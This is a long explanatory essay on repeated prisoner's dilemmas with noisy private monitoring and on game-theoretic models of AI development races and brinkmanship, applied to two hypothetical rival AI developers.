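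*Evolutionary dynamics of memory-based strategies in repeated and structured social interactions* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion for evolving populations. It uses an index that is lower when repetition helps cooperation more. For strategies that respond in a fixed way to the rival's last move, the index is 5 without errors but infinite with any execution error, so repetition no longer helps. Fixed strategies that also depend on the player's own last move keep some of the benefit of repetition if errors are rare.

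The even split requires errors to be equally likely in both directions. A tit-for-tat player copies the move it saw, so a perception error has the same effect as an execution error. If each player misreads cooperation with probability a and defection with probability b, each cooperates in b/(a + b) of rounds in the long run. If misreading cooperation is four times as common as misreading defection, they cooperate 20% of the time and have an average payoff of 1.56. If they never misread defections, as in Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model, both end up defecting forever.

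Signorino (1996), in *Simulating International Cooperation under Uncertainty*, studied one-sided noise as a problem of international security and trade. He found that errors towards cooperation and errors towards defection have very different effects. Errors towards cooperation can bring forgiving strategies out of perpetual defection or out-of-step retaliation, but they also leave those strategies open to exploitation. The direction of the mistakes a simulation's observation rule makes can therefore matter more than their frequency.

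### How much forgiveness is safe?

*Generous tit-for-tat* always cooperates after seeing cooperation and sometimes after seeing a defection. Forgiving too often would encourage South to cheat, and the strategy has to deter two kinds of cheating.

Suppose North forgives each defection with probability q. If South defects once, it gains 5 − 3 = 2. South then goes back to cooperating, but North retaliates in the next round with probability 1 − q, and South gets 0 instead of 3. The expected loss is 3(1 − q), which is at least as large as the gain if q is no more than 1/3. South could also defect in every round. It would then average 5q + (1 − q), which stays below the 3 it gets from cooperation if q is less than 1/2. The tighter limit is 1/3, so North can forgive up to one defection in three. (This assumes that South cares as much about later rounds as about the current one.)

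With T for the payoff from defecting on a cooperator (5 here), R for mutual cooperation (3), P for mutual defection (1) and S for cooperating with a defector (0), *Evolution of cooperation in a particular case of the infinitely repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with three strategies* (2015) gives Molander's general limit as the smaller of

(2R − S − T)/(R − S) and (R − P)/(T − P).

If T were 5.5 instead of 5, the limit on forgiveness would be one in six. The limit depends on the rival's payoffs, because forgiveness must not give the rival a reason to cheat. A real developer doesn't know how much its rival would gain by rushing, so it can only guess how forgiving to be.

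Forgiveness keeps cooperation going because it makes retaliation die out. *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games* (2026) defines *reciprocity* as how strongly a player's behaviour depends on the rival's last move. Tit-for-tat has a reciprocity of 1, so each defection provokes another. If both players forgive one defection in three, each defection has a 2/3 chance of provoking another, and a single mistake leads to two further defections on average. With 1% execution errors, each player then cooperates about 97% of the time and has an average payoff of 2.97 per round, compared with 2.25 under strict tit-for-tat.

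The biologist Martin Nowak and the mathematician Karl Sigmund found in 1992 that generosity could also emerge by selection. They generated 99 random strategies that respond only to the rival's last move, added one close to tit-for-tat, and let the more successful strategies become more common. At first, the strategy closest to always defecting seemed likely to take over. Then the near-copy of tit-for-tat spread, and much later it was replaced by the strategy closest to forgiving one defection in three. Generous tit-for-tat does badly among defectors, so it needed stricter players to reduce their numbers first. The 2015 paper studies a simpler contest between three strategies and proves that the generous one wins from some starting mixes, so its success depends partly on the rivals it meets early on.

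*Cooperative Strategies in Low Noise Environments* (1996), a comment on the sociologist Peter Kollock's work, reports that he also found forgiving strategies did better than tit for tat in simulations with perception errors.

### What happens when a player accepts its punishment?

Generous strategies forgive deliberate cheating as well as accidents. *Contrite tit-for-tat*, which the economist Robert Sugden proposed in 1986, tracks who is at fault by giving each player a good or bad *standing*. Cooperating puts a player in good standing. Defecting puts it in bad standing, unless it was in good standing and its rival was in bad standing, in which case the defection counts as justified retaliation. The strategy defects only when its own standing is good and its rival's is bad.

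Suppose both developers play this way and a team at South releases a model without permission.

1. South defects by mistake and loses its good standing.
2. North retaliates and keeps its good standing. South cooperates, accepts the retaliation and recovers its own.
3. Both are in good standing, so both cooperate.

Now suppose South cooperates but North's analysts see a defection. The table shows what each side would write in its private history.

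| Round | North | South | At fault, on North's record | At fault, on South's record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cooperates | Cooperates, but North sees a defection | South | Nobody |
| 2 | Defects | Cooperates | Nobody | North |
| 3 | Cooperates | Defects | South | Nobody |
| 4 | Defects | Cooperates | Nobody | North |

Both players accept punishment when they believe they are at fault, but each believes that all its own defections are justified, so neither apologizes. Boerlijst, Nowak and Sigmund show that the players keep retaliating in alternation, as they do under tit-for-tat, with an average payoff of 2.5 until another error changes the pattern.

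A public record would solve this problem. If both sides relied on the same inspectors and worked out each other's standing from the published reports, a false report against South would lead to only one round of retaliation. But South would have to accept punishment for something it had not done, which could be hard to defend to its own board.

*Pavlov* can restore cooperation without determining which player was at fault. It cooperates if both players made the same move in the previous round and defects otherwise. If both players use it and one defects by mistake, both defect in the next round because their moves differed. Their moves then match, so both return to cooperation. Recovery from a perception error takes one round longer, because the player that misread its rival first defects alone.

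Pavlov is vulnerable because it cooperates with a constant defector every second round and punishes defection too lightly for the payoffs used here. A player who defects against it gets 5, then 1 when both defect. That total of 6 equals the payoff from two rounds of cooperation, so defecting is better for anyone who values earlier payoffs even slightly more than later ones. Boerlijst and colleagues therefore propose *Prudent Pavlov*, which returns to cooperation only after two rounds of mutual defection. With these payoffs, it can resist rival strategies if the chance of another round is above about 62%.

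The table below counts the total defections by two players with the same strategy before they return to cooperation. The count includes the original mistake if it was a defection, and assumes no further errors.

| Strategy | After an execution error | After a perception error |
|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | No return | No return |
| Generous tit-for-tat (forgives one in three) | 3 on average | 2 on average |
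| Contrite tit-for-tat | 2 | No return |
| Pavlov | 3 | 3 |
| Prudent Pavlov | 5 | 5 |

Contrition restores cooperation after execution errors with the smallest loss, but it does not help with the perception errors that arise from private records. Many of the simulation studies include only execution errors, so their findings about contrition may not apply when records are private.

*How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Wu and Axelrod, 1995) compares generosity, contrition and Pavlov using tournaments, theory and an ecological simulation, in which successful strategies become more common. The program on *Coping With Noise* (1996), a page from the University of Michigan's Center for the Study of Complex Systems, implements the 63 rules from the second round of Axelrod's tournament. Generous tit-for-tat was highly effective against players that had not adapted to noise.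 Against players that had adapted, contrite tit-for-tat was even better at quickly restoring cooperation. Pavlov was not robust. But the noise consisted of random errors in implementing a choice, so the study does not support relying on contrition when two rivals spy on each other.

Boerlijst and colleagues ran evolutionary simulations of at least a million steps, in which random new strategies kept appearing and each intended move had a 0.1% chance of failing. They started 100 runs from a population of constant defectors with the temptation payoff T at 5.5. Contrite tit-for-tat or a similar strategy took over in 79 runs, and *Remorse* or a similar strategy took over in the other 21. Remorse cooperates only if it is in bad standing or both players cooperated in the previous round. With T at 3.5, contrite strategies won 71 runs, Pavlov-like ones won 20, and the remaining nine ended in a pattern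 that alternates between mutual cooperation and mutual defection. All the errors were execution errors, and both players always agreed on each other's standing.

Another approach is to try to tell accidental defections from intended ones. Au and Nau (2006) describe such a strategy in *Is it Accidental or Intentional?*. *Evolutionary dynamics under coordinated reciprocity* (2025) presents a strategy that corrects errors and returns to mutual cooperation when both players use the same threshold. Cooperation is highest when the thresholds match, so this strategy also depends on some agreement between the players, though on a threshold rather than on what happened.

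### Why the threat of punishment unravels

The simulations fix each player's strategy in advance and don't test whether a player would want to follow it. A player using *grim trigger*, for example, cooperates until it sees a defection and then defects forever. This can sustain cooperation when players are patient and the record is public, because both sides know when the punishment has begun. It can fail when records are private, even if errors are very rare.

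Suppose North and South both plan to follow grim trigger, and each independently misreads 1% of moves. In round 1, North sees a defection. It knows that South planned to cooperate, so it concludes that its own analysts made a mistake. There is a 99% chance that South saw North cooperate and will cooperate again.

North is therefore in nearly the same position as in round 1, when it was sure that South would cooperate. If North was patient enough not to start a conflict then, it still is, so it ignores the signal. South can work out that North would also ignore a real defection. Nothing then deters South from cheating, and the agreement breaks down.

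Cooperation can also fail because players are so confident in each other's plans that they explain away all evidence of cheating. In the spirals of the last section, players instead took misread moves too seriously because they doubted each other's aims. *Instability of Belief-free Equilibria* (Heller, 2017) describes a 1991 result by the economist Hitoshi Matsushima that makes the point more formally. If errors are independent and players disregard past events that do not affect payoffs, constant defection is the only equilibrium without randomization.

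Randomization can make the signal believable again. Suppose South starts by defecting 10% of the time. A hostile signal with a 1% error rate then raises the probability that South defected from 10% to about 92%, as in the earlier example of Bayes' rule, so North has a reason to act on it. Tadashi Sekiguchi showed in 1997 that players who randomize can get close to full cooperation in some prisoner's dilemmas if private monitoring is almost perfect. They must accept a little deliberate defection to keep the threat of punishment credible.

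Cooperation is easier to sustain if the two sides tend to make the same mistakes. Heller notes that if private signals are almost perfectly correlated, equilibria of the game with public signals remain equilibria as long as the players have bounded memory. Mailath and Morris proved results of this kind. Two developers that rely on the same satellite pictures, and nearly always interpret them the same way, might therefore be able to keep an agreement that would fail if each relied on its own spies. Grim trigger has unbounded memory, and in some versions of the prisoner's dilemma it fails even when the two records are almost identical.

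### Strategies that work whatever the rival saw

Until about 2000, a major obstacle was that players had to form beliefs about each other's private histories, then beliefs about those beliefs. In *Belief-free Equilibria in Repeated Games*, Ely, Hörner and Olszewski credit Michele Piccione, and Jeffrey Ely and Juuso Välimäki, with finding strategies in 2002 that avoid this. In a *belief-free equilibrium*, each player's strategy is a best reply whatever the other player has seen, so neither has to guess what the other has seen.

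A small example shows how this is possible. Suppose first that there are no errors, and that North follows these rules:

- After South cooperates, North cooperates.
- After South defects, North cooperates with probability 1/3 if North itself cooperated in that round, and with probability 2/3 if North defected.

If South cooperates in a given round, it gets 3 points when North also cooperates and 0 when North defects. North's next move is the same either way, so North's cooperation is worth 3 points to South.

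Suppose South considers defecting. If North is cooperating, South gains 2 immediately, but defecting lowers the chance that North cooperates in the next round from 1 to 1/3, an expected loss of 2/3 × 3, or 2. If North is defecting, South gains 1 by defecting but lowers the chance from 1 to 2/3, an expected loss of 1/3 × 3, or 1. Gain and loss cancel in both cases. South averages 3 whatever it does, so it doesn't need to know what North saw or will do next. It is also willing to follow the same rules, and if it does, North is in the same position.

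Boerlijst and colleagues call strategies of this kind *equalizers* and derived a family of them for the game without private errors. The method still works when errors are rare. If each side misreads 1% of moves, the two chances of forgiveness have to fall to about 32% and 66%, and the average payoff falls to about 2.98. Ely and Välimäki proved more generally that sufficiently patient players can come as close as they like to full cooperation if private monitoring is accurate enough.

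But a player that gains nothing by cheating also gains nothing by cooperating or punishing, and Heller shows that this indifference makes such equilibria fragile. In the 1% example, suppose a large population follows these rules and a few newcomers always defect. The newcomers average 2.98 against the majority, the same as majority members average against each other. When two newcomers meet, they each get 1, while a majority member gets about 0.5 against a newcomer. The newcomers therefore do slightly better overall, and defection spreads.

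Heller combines this with a 2013 result by Takuo Sugaya and Satoru Takahashi that, generically, only belief-free equilibria survive small changes in how players monitor each other. He suggests that constant defection may be the only outcome of the repeated prisoner's dilemma that is robust to small changes in both monitoring and the opponents a player meets. He leaves open whether a new kind of strategy could sustain stable cooperation when the players' errors are independent.

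Heller's result concerns a large population in which successful strategies spread, so it does not apply directly to two AI developers. His objection still seems serious. A board seems unlikely to randomize its response to an apparent breach with exactly the right odds when it expects to do equally well by responding in any other way.

### Does it help to talk?

Olivier Compte, and separately Michihiro Kandori and Hitoshi Matsushima, showed in 1998 that players can also sustain cooperation by publicly reporting their private signals during the game, possibly after a delay. The reports form a public history on which players can base punishments. Heller explains that these strategies leave each player indifferent between lying and telling the truth about what it saw, while giving it a strict incentive to play as agreed. Unlike the belief-free strategies, these equilibria pass his tests of neutral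 and weak stability.

*Sufficient communication in repeated games with imperfect private monitoring* extends the result to more games by letting players publish all the private information that could affect their future play. This requirement is demanding for North and South. South could clear up its mistake about the new access rules by explaining why it expected retaliation, but it would have to admit that it had stolen the weights.

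The messages don't have to be verifiable. Sugaya (2012), in *The Nash-Threat Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Private Monitoring and Public Communication*, assumes only *cheap talk*, meaning messages that don't reduce the sender's payoff. If the signals are informative enough about each player's moves, sufficiently patient players can sustain any feasible outcome that is better for everyone than an equilibrium of the single round. In this prisoner's dilemma, that means any feasible outcome in which both players' average payoffs are above 1.

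Rivals in an arms race may have no channel for such reports, or may refuse to use one. The alternative is *tacit bargaining*, the subject of George Downs and David Rocke's 1990 book on arms races. Each state tries to influence the other through what it builds rather than what it says. Its weapons programme is then both an action and a signal, and the rival can misread it in either role.

In theory, players can cooperate without communicating. A *folk theorem* states that sufficiently patient players can sustain any feasible outcome that gives each of them more than it could guarantee itself alone. Sugaya (2022), in *Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Private Monitoring*, proves that this holds for almost all two-player games with private monitoring if each player can receive enough different signals. The players need neither cheap talk nor a shared random device such as a public coin toss.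 Unlike Ely and Välimäki's result, Sugaya's doesn't require nearly perfect monitoring.

The theorem shows only which outcomes are possible. These include outcomes just above constant mutual defection as well as near-perfect cooperation, and the theorem gives no reason to expect one rather than the other. It also doesn't show that real players would find the strategies, which can be very complicated. A developer whose analysts can only report "peaceful" or "hostile" may not receive enough different signals for the theorem to apply. The theorem also requires players to be "sufficiently patient", which may mean more patient than any company or government is.

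*Monitoring versus Discounting in Repeated Games* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2023) derives an upper bound on how strong players' incentives can be, given how much they discount the future, how precise their monitoring is and how much their payoffs vary. The bound applies to both public and private monitoring. If signals are poor and the players are too impatient, no combination of forgiveness and punishment can make cooperation worthwhile. A chief executive who expects the AI race to end within two years may be unable to threaten a rival with enough future punishment to sustain cooperation, even with fairly good analysts.

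## Is a technology race safer when rivals can see each other's progress?

Accurate information about a rival's progress can make a race to build a dangerous technology less safe, whereas in the repeated games players got into trouble because their records contained errors. If South learns that it is only slightly behind North, it may skip safety tests to overtake.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race to build the first powerful AI. The uncertainty in the model is about each developer's capability, which is part of its type, not its moves. The paper concludes that information about capabilities makes the race more dangerous. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) generalizes the model and finds that openness about capabilities can also make the race safer, especially when luck strongly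 affects who wins.

### A race in which safety costs performance

Each developer has a random capability x, with every value between 0 and a maximum X equally likely. Each developer then chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (full safety). Its performance is x − s, and the developer with the higher performance builds the AI first. The AI works with a probability equal to the winner's safety level. Otherwise it causes a disaster that is equally bad for both.

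A developer that wins safely gets 1, and its rival gets 1 − η, where η is *enmity*. A disaster gives both developers 0. Developers don't mind who wins if η is 0, but they consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster if η is 1.

The maximum X measures how large differences in capability can be relative to the delay caused by safety precautions. Suppose full safety would delay any developer by three months. If the best possible developer is nine months faster than the worst, the maximum X is 3. If the best is only three months faster, the maximum X is 1, and a developer can make up for a lack of ability by skipping safety precautions.

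How much safety the developers choose depends on what they know. Suppose first that neither knows any capability, even its own. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the state of AI research in 2013, when people knew what resources they had but not how hard the problem was. Both developers choose the same safety level, so each has an even chance of winning. If North cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/X. Each loss that becomes a win is worth ηs to North, because it gets s instead of (1 − η)s. But in the half of cases where North would have won anyway, its AI is now more dangerous by ε. Gain and loss balance when

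s = X / (2η).

Now suppose each developer knows its own capability but not its rival's. Emery-Xu and colleagues consider this case more realistic, and mention that the Soviet Union ran its biological weapons programme in "closed cities" that most maps left out. In equilibrium,

s = x / (1 + η).

Weak developers take the most risk. They rarely win, so they rarely have to live with the danger of their own AI.

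If everyone knows every capability, the leader looks at the gap between itself and the laggard. To overtake, the laggard would have to set its safety lower than the leader's by at least the gap. Winning would then give it at most s − gap, while losing gives it (1 − η)s. The leader chooses the highest safety level that doesn't tempt the laggard to try this, which is

s = gap / η.

Safety can't exceed 1 in any of the three cases. The table shows the model's chance of disaster when η is 0.9, calculated from Armstrong and colleagues' formulas. These figures don't describe any real race.

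| Maximum capability (X) | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.44 | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| 1.44 | 0.20 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.13 | 0.27 |

### Why it can help or hurt to know the gap

Suppose X is 1 and North's capability is 0.8. If capabilities are private, North chooses a safety level of 0.42 whatever South's capability is, so North's AI has a 58% chance of causing a disaster. If capabilities are public and South's is 0.5, the gap is only 0.3, so North cuts its safety level to 0.33 and the risk rises to 67%. If South's capability is 0.1, the larger gap lets North raise its safety level to 0.78, and the risk falls to 22%.

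Albert Einstein's regret about the atomic bomb is an example of the second effect. After the war, he said he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known the Germans would fail to build one.

With η at 0.9 and X at 1, openness makes the leader more careful if the laggard has less than about 53% of the leader's capability. This happens in about 53% of races, and the two effects of openness nearly cancel out. With X at 3, a developer with a capability above 1.9 is fully safe when capabilities are private, so openness can only make it less careful. The private race is dangerous only when both developers are below 1.9, which happens 40% of the time. The public race is dangerous when they are within 0.9 of each other, which happens 51% of the time, and its average risk in those cases is higher than that of the dangerous private races. As X grows further, the chance that both developers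 are below 1.9 falls as 1/X², while the chance that they are within 0.9 of each other falls only as roughly 1/X.

When enmity is lower, the public race stays safer than the private one over a wider range of X, up to about 1.67 if η is 0.5, compared with about 1.44 if η is 0.9. Armstrong and colleagues summarize their result as more knowledge meaning more danger, but they acknowledge in their detailed discussion that moving from private to public knowledge does not always increase the danger. They suggest encouraging developers to share more where capability differences and enmity are both low, and to keep their knowledge to themselves otherwise. They also warn that secrecy can undermine the trust developers need to reach agreements.

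In this model, the race is never safer when developers know their own capability than when they know nothing. When capabilities are private, even the most capable developer, with x equal to X, chooses a safety level of X/(1 + η). This is no higher than the X/(2η) that everyone chooses when they know nothing, because η is at most 1. With X at 1 and η at 0.9, the two levels are 0.53 and 0.56.

Strong developers also cut safety, even though the strongest is almost sure to win and so has good reason to be careful. They do so because the weak developers' gambling brings everyone's performance closer together. In this example, performances spread over a range of 0.47 instead of 1, so the same cut in safety lets a developer overtake about twice as many possible rivals.

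Emery-Xu and colleagues extend this result to races in which luck matters. The result is hard to apply, since a developer can hardly avoid learning something about its own ability. It also covers only technical capability, and knowing one's own stakes in a standoff may have different effects.

### How decisive is a small lead?

In the original model, the developer with the higher performance always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues instead give North, with performance k₁, a chance of beating South, with performance k₂, of

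e^(m·k₁) / (e^(m·k₁) + e^(m·k₂)).

The number m is called *decisiveness*. A lead of 0.2 gives North a 50% chance of winning if m is 0, 55% if m is 1, 77% if m is 6 and 98% if m is 20. As m goes to infinity, the result approaches that of the original model. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect m to be low when researchers are still searching through many possible ideas, and high when a technology is a new version of an existing one.

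The effect of m is clearest when two developers have the same capability and both know it. If North cuts its safety by ε, its chance of winning rises by about mε/4. Balancing this gain against the added danger, as before, gives a safety level of 2/(mη). With η at 0.9, both developers are fully safe if m is below about 2.2. Their safety falls to 0.37 if m is 6 and to 0.11 if m is 20. A close race is therefore only dangerous if the developers can gain enough by reducing safety.

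Emery-Xu and colleagues simulated a race with X at 1.44 and η at 0.9. Openness made the race safer when m was below 6 and more dangerous when m was above 6. Developers who know they are close to their rivals respond strongly to m, because a small change in performance has the largest effect on their chances of winning. When capabilities are private, much of the danger comes from weak developers, whose choices change more slowly as m falls.

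This example gives only limited support for secrecy in very decisive races. In the table, the public and private risks are both about 0.49 when the better performer always wins, so the extra danger of openness fades again as m becomes very large. The case for secrecy is stronger if X is 3, because openness then doubles the risk in that limit.

Emery-Xu and colleagues use the atomic bomb to illustrate how m can rise during a race. In 1939–40, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from 1 pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet scientists were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed enough for the US to forecast accurately how long a bomb would take. American spending on the project rose sharply. The US later carried out the first test even though the physicist Edward Teller had worried that it could ignite the atmosphere. His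 colleagues had shown that this was improbable but remained worried until after the test.

This timing fits the model, but the growing secrecy and spending also coincided with a world war. In a note, Emery-Xu and colleagues cite Daniel Ellsberg's claim that the project went on taking unnecessary risks after it was clear that Germany would lose, which fear of a close rival can't explain.

Nobody seems to know the value of m for AI development. Emery-Xu and colleagues say it is difficult to quantify, and they infer it from how confidently people talk about progress. Their model also assumes that all players agree on it. They warn that unfounded hype about rapid and certain progress could make a race more dangerous, because developers who believe small leads are decisive will cut more corners.

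### More rivals, shared dangers and shared prizes

Most races to build AI have more than two participants. With five developers, X at 3 and η at 0.9, Armstrong and colleagues' formulas give a risk of 33% if no developer knows any capability, even its own, 46% if capabilities are private and 51% if they are public. For two developers, the risks are 0%, 13% and 27%. If X is much larger and capabilities are private, adding developers can make the race safer, because a weak developer is less likely to win. With X at 10 and capabilities private, going from two developers to five lowers the risk from about 1.2% to 0.3%.

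The basic model also assumes that only the winner can cause a disaster, but a losing developer might run dangerous tests as well. Emery-Xu and colleagues therefore make overall safety a weighted average of the winner's and loser's safety levels. Each developer then suffers less from its own carelessness, so both choose to be less safe. If the two levels count equally, X is 1, η is 0.9 and the better performer always wins, the risk of disaster with no information rises from 0.44 to 0.69. In simulations with public information, the risk also rose as the loser's safety came to matter more.

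One proposed remedy is to make losing the race less bad for developers. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, add an agreement that the winner will donate part of any enormous profits to good causes. Suppose the winner donates half, and developers value each donated dollar at 80% of a dollar they keep. By Bova and colleagues' formula, this lowers the effective enmity from 0.9 to 0.5. With X at 1, the risk under public information then falls from 0.63 to 0.42. They also find that firms rarely want to back out of such an agreement after learning each other's capabilities. This assumes that the winner keeps its promise, which they recognize could be hard to enforce against a company that has just become extremely powerful.

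### Do four historical races fit?

Emery-Xu and colleagues compare the model with four historical cases, one for each combination of a large or small gap and public or private information. In their table, they rate only the risk that the laggard took, not the total danger of each case.

| Case | Information | Gap with the leader | Laggard's risk, as they rate it |
|---|---|---|---|
| US–Soviet missile race | Private | Large | High |
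| Space race | Public | Small | High |
| South Africa's nuclear weapons | Private | Small | Low |
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | Public | Large | Low |

In October 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". The US Air Force estimated that the Soviet Union would have hundreds of long-range missiles as early as 1959. By 1961 the US had learned that the Soviet Union had only four, compared with its own 40. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that the US expanded its missile force because it thought it was behind, and that it might not have done so if the Soviet Union had been able to back up its claims.

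But the US had over 1,000 missiles by 1965, so more than 95% of the build-up came after the US discovered its mistake. The US may have committed to some of those missiles earlier, but the false estimate seems unlikely to explain most of them. The number of missiles also doesn't measure how safely the US developed them. And the US was ahead, so the large gap in the table existed only in American estimates. By contrast, players in the model's private case are uncertain about their rivals but have accurate beliefs about the odds.

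The case is also weak evidence for the model because it can fit two different accounts. In the published article, the Soviet Union tries to persuade American leaders that their country is too far behind to compete, and the plan backfires. In an August 2023 manuscript of the same article, Emery-Xu and colleagues wrote that Soviet leaders knew they were ahead and so developed their missiles more slowly.

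The space race is a better match. The US had underestimated Soviet progress, and President Eisenhower had not given the American satellite programme high priority. He gave it more after the launch of Sputnik in October 1957 made Soviet progress public. An American launch failed in December, and another succeeded in January 1958. This is good evidence that a visible achievement can speed up a close rival. It's less clear that Sputnik made the race dangerous in the model's sense, because a failed satellite launch doesn't harm both countries equally.

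South Africa worked on nuclear weapons in secret from 1971, completed its first in 1979 and had built five more by 1990. Emery-Xu and colleagues credit the secrecy with preventing a race, but it isn't obvious who the close rival was. They name the United States and the Soviet Union as the hostile powers, and both were far ahead of South Africa. They also say South Africa had a different reason for secrecy, which was to avoid isolation or retaliation.

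Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries such as Argentina and Brazil had the technical ability to build nuclear weapons but did not. Emery-Xu and colleagues attribute this to the large and well-known gap between these countries and the nuclear powers, and explain North Korea's programme by its higher enmity. But the treaty also offers technology to countries that comply, and countries that race risk international retaliation. Either incentive could explain the restraint without the model.

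Emery-Xu and colleagues call these cases illustrations, which seems right because they chose only one case for each cell, had no measure of safety, and couldn't hold enmity or decisiveness constant.

### What a single choice leaves out

These models also leave out the kind of error seen in the missile race, when the US misjudged what the Soviet Union had done and corrected its estimate years later. In the models of Armstrong and Emery-Xu, each developer chooses a safety level once, at the same time as its rival, and the race ends. Neither side has a history to misread, and there is no later move for the rival to explain. Developers either know a capability exactly or know only the odds. They can have doubts about each other's types, which resemble mistrust, but they cannot misperceive or misunderstand each other.

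The formulas can still suggest how much a mistake might matter. In the public race where North's capability is 0.8 and South's is 0.1, suppose North's analysts wrongly put South at 0.7 and North treats their estimate as certain. North would cut its safety from 0.78 to 0.11, raising the risk from its own AI from 22% to 89%. This calculation only applies the leader's rule to a wrong estimate. A full model would also have to specify what South sees and whether North knows that its analysts can be wrong.

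In the model, a developer's capability is also fixed before the race begins, but in practice learning about a rival can change it. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite an estimate that spying shortened the Soviet atomic bomb programme by a year or two. If North copies South's methods or steals its model weights, it closes the gap as well as learning its size. Disclosure can speed up a whole field in the same way. *Universal Dynamics of Punctuated Progress* (2026) presents a model in which records fall faster when competitors can see the best existing solution, because they can adopt it and make small improvements. If solutions are secret, competitors have to refine weaker versions or attempt larger leaps.

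### Races with unseen milestones

Models of races over time include part of the history. *Designing Dynamic Contests*, by Bimpikis, Ehsani and Mostagir, studies two competitors who must complete two stages. Nobody knows at the start whether the first stage is possible. Each competitor sees its own progress but learns about its rival's only if the organizer announces it.

Suppose North and South both think there is an even chance that the first stage is possible. If it is, each has a 50% chance of completing it within a year. After a year without success, North's confidence falls to 33% if it can't see South's progress. North also has to allow for the possibility that South has already finished the stage. If progress is visible and South has failed too, North's confidence falls further, to 20%. If South has succeeded, North knows that the stage is possible but also that it is behind. (This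 example ignores the chance that someone has already completed the second stage.)

A rival's success therefore makes North more willing to continue because it proves that the goal is possible (the *encouragement effect*), but less willing because North now has a smaller chance of winning (the *competition effect*). Bimpikis and colleagues compare contests that have the same expected prize budget and a final prize large enough to keep a competitor in the race when it knows it is behind. Someone is more likely to complete the project if progress is hidden, because competitors who see each other fail give up sooner. But those who do complete it finish sooner on average when progress is visible. When progress is hidden, a competitor might give up without learning that its rival has shown the first stage to be possible.

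In Bimpikis and colleagues' model, the organizer does better with a suitably timed *silent period*, announcing nothing until a set date and then revealing any progress, than with continuous disclosure. The silent period also beats complete secrecy about the first stage if the second stage is very slow and the project looks unpromising enough at the start. Other contest models also favour partial or complete secrecy in some conditions. Halac, Kartik and Liu, in *Contests for Experimentation*, find that a hidden contest with a shared prize often beats a public one in which the winner takes all. Khorasani, Körpeoğlu and Krishnan (2024), in *Dynamic Development Contests*, derive a policy under which an organizer with a limited budget discloses each change in the competition with a probability that never falls over time.

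These contest organizers want a quick success, and competitors have no option to cut safety, so the results can't show whether disclosure would make an AI race safer. If faster development leaves less time for precautions, the disclosure policy that is best for a contest organizer could be the worst one for everyone else.

Players who can't see each other's progress can also end up pursuing a prize that someone else has already won. *Asymmetric Information Acquisition Games* (Singh and Kavitha, 2020) studies players who try to open a series of locks in a fixed order before a deadline. A player learns whether someone else got to a lock first only by reaching it. In equilibrium, each player tries as hard as it can until a certain time, then stops.

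Suppose two players compete for a single lock, and a player trying at full speed reaches it once a year on average, at a cost of a quarter of the prize per year. Each player should keep trying for about 17 months, by which time there is a 75% chance that its rival has already taken the lock. Singh and Kavitha's players can only waste effort, but an AI developer in this position might still be cutting corners to win a race that it had already lost.

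*Private Information Acquisition and Preemption* (2022) gives company research as an example of the same problem. A firm may not notice that it has fallen behind, or that a rival has quietly given up on a project that can't work. Firms sometimes deliberately delay or conceal intermediate results, as in the two-stage race in *Dynamic R&D Competition under Uncertainty and Strategic Disclosure* (2016).

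Seeing a rival's moves also matters for agreements to slow down. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two AI firms can hold their speed to a safe limit, but each detects a breach by the other only after a delay, and they race at full speed if they find one. Whether the threat of racing deters breaches depends on the risk of catastrophe.

- If the risk is low, both firms would rather race together than slow down together, so the threat of a race deters nobody.
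- If the risk is high enough, neither firm wants to race even if its rival would never find out.
- In between, the agreement holds only if the delay is short enough, because a firm that cheats gains a lead until its rival notices.

Joint racing is an equilibrium in all three ranges, so even immediate detection wouldn't guarantee that the firms slow down. But in the middle range, openness can help in a way the one-shot models can't include, because North can make its restraint depend on seeing South's. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest extending their model to agreements of this kind.

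Here the danger comes from late information, but false information could be just as damaging because the firms' threat works like grim trigger. If each firm had a 1% chance every month of mistakenly detecting a breach, and both kept to their plans, the agreement would have only about a 30% chance of surviving five years without a false alarm.

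## Does better private information calm or worsen a standoff?

The race models dealt with what developers know about capabilities, but a side can also be unsure what winning would be worth to it. Sorokin and Winter (2026), in *Informational Effects in Conflict Escalation*, study standoffs in which each side has a private estimate of this value. If the two sides start out alike, improving the accuracy of both estimates makes a peaceful end more likely. But if they start out unequally informed, giving one of them more information can make disaster more likely.

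### Brinkmanship as a war of attrition

In this section, North and South are the governments behind the two developers. Suppose North discovers that South stole its model weights, and the two governments start attacking each other's data centres. Any attack could accidentally spread to a power grid and start a war that neither wants. Either side can end the danger by giving way, but each hopes the other will do so first.

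This is *brinkmanship*, which the economist Thomas Schelling analyzed in a book first published in 1960. A state can't credibly threaten to start a nuclear war on purpose if the war would destroy it too, but it can credibly take steps that might lead to one. Schelling (1980) gives the example of a driver whose hitchhiker pulls a gun. The driver can speed up until the hitchhiker throws the gun out of the window, but he shares the risk of a crash. If the car were safe below sixty and certain to crash at sixty, the driver would never go that fast, and the hitchhiker would ignore the threat.

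In *Nuclear Deterrence Theory, Nuclear Proliferation, and National Missile Defense*, Powell (2003) compares such a crisis to an auction in which states bid risk. The higher bidder wins, but both sides run the risk that the lower bidder chose, because the crisis lasts until that side gives way. Game theorists call this kind of contest, in which the expected harm to both sides grows until one quits, a *war of attrition*. Leaders in such a contest need not be reckless. Powell cites the historian Marc Trachtenberg, who concluded that officials in the Cuban missile crisis thought nuclear war could begin without anyone deciding to start it, and accepted some risk of it anyway.

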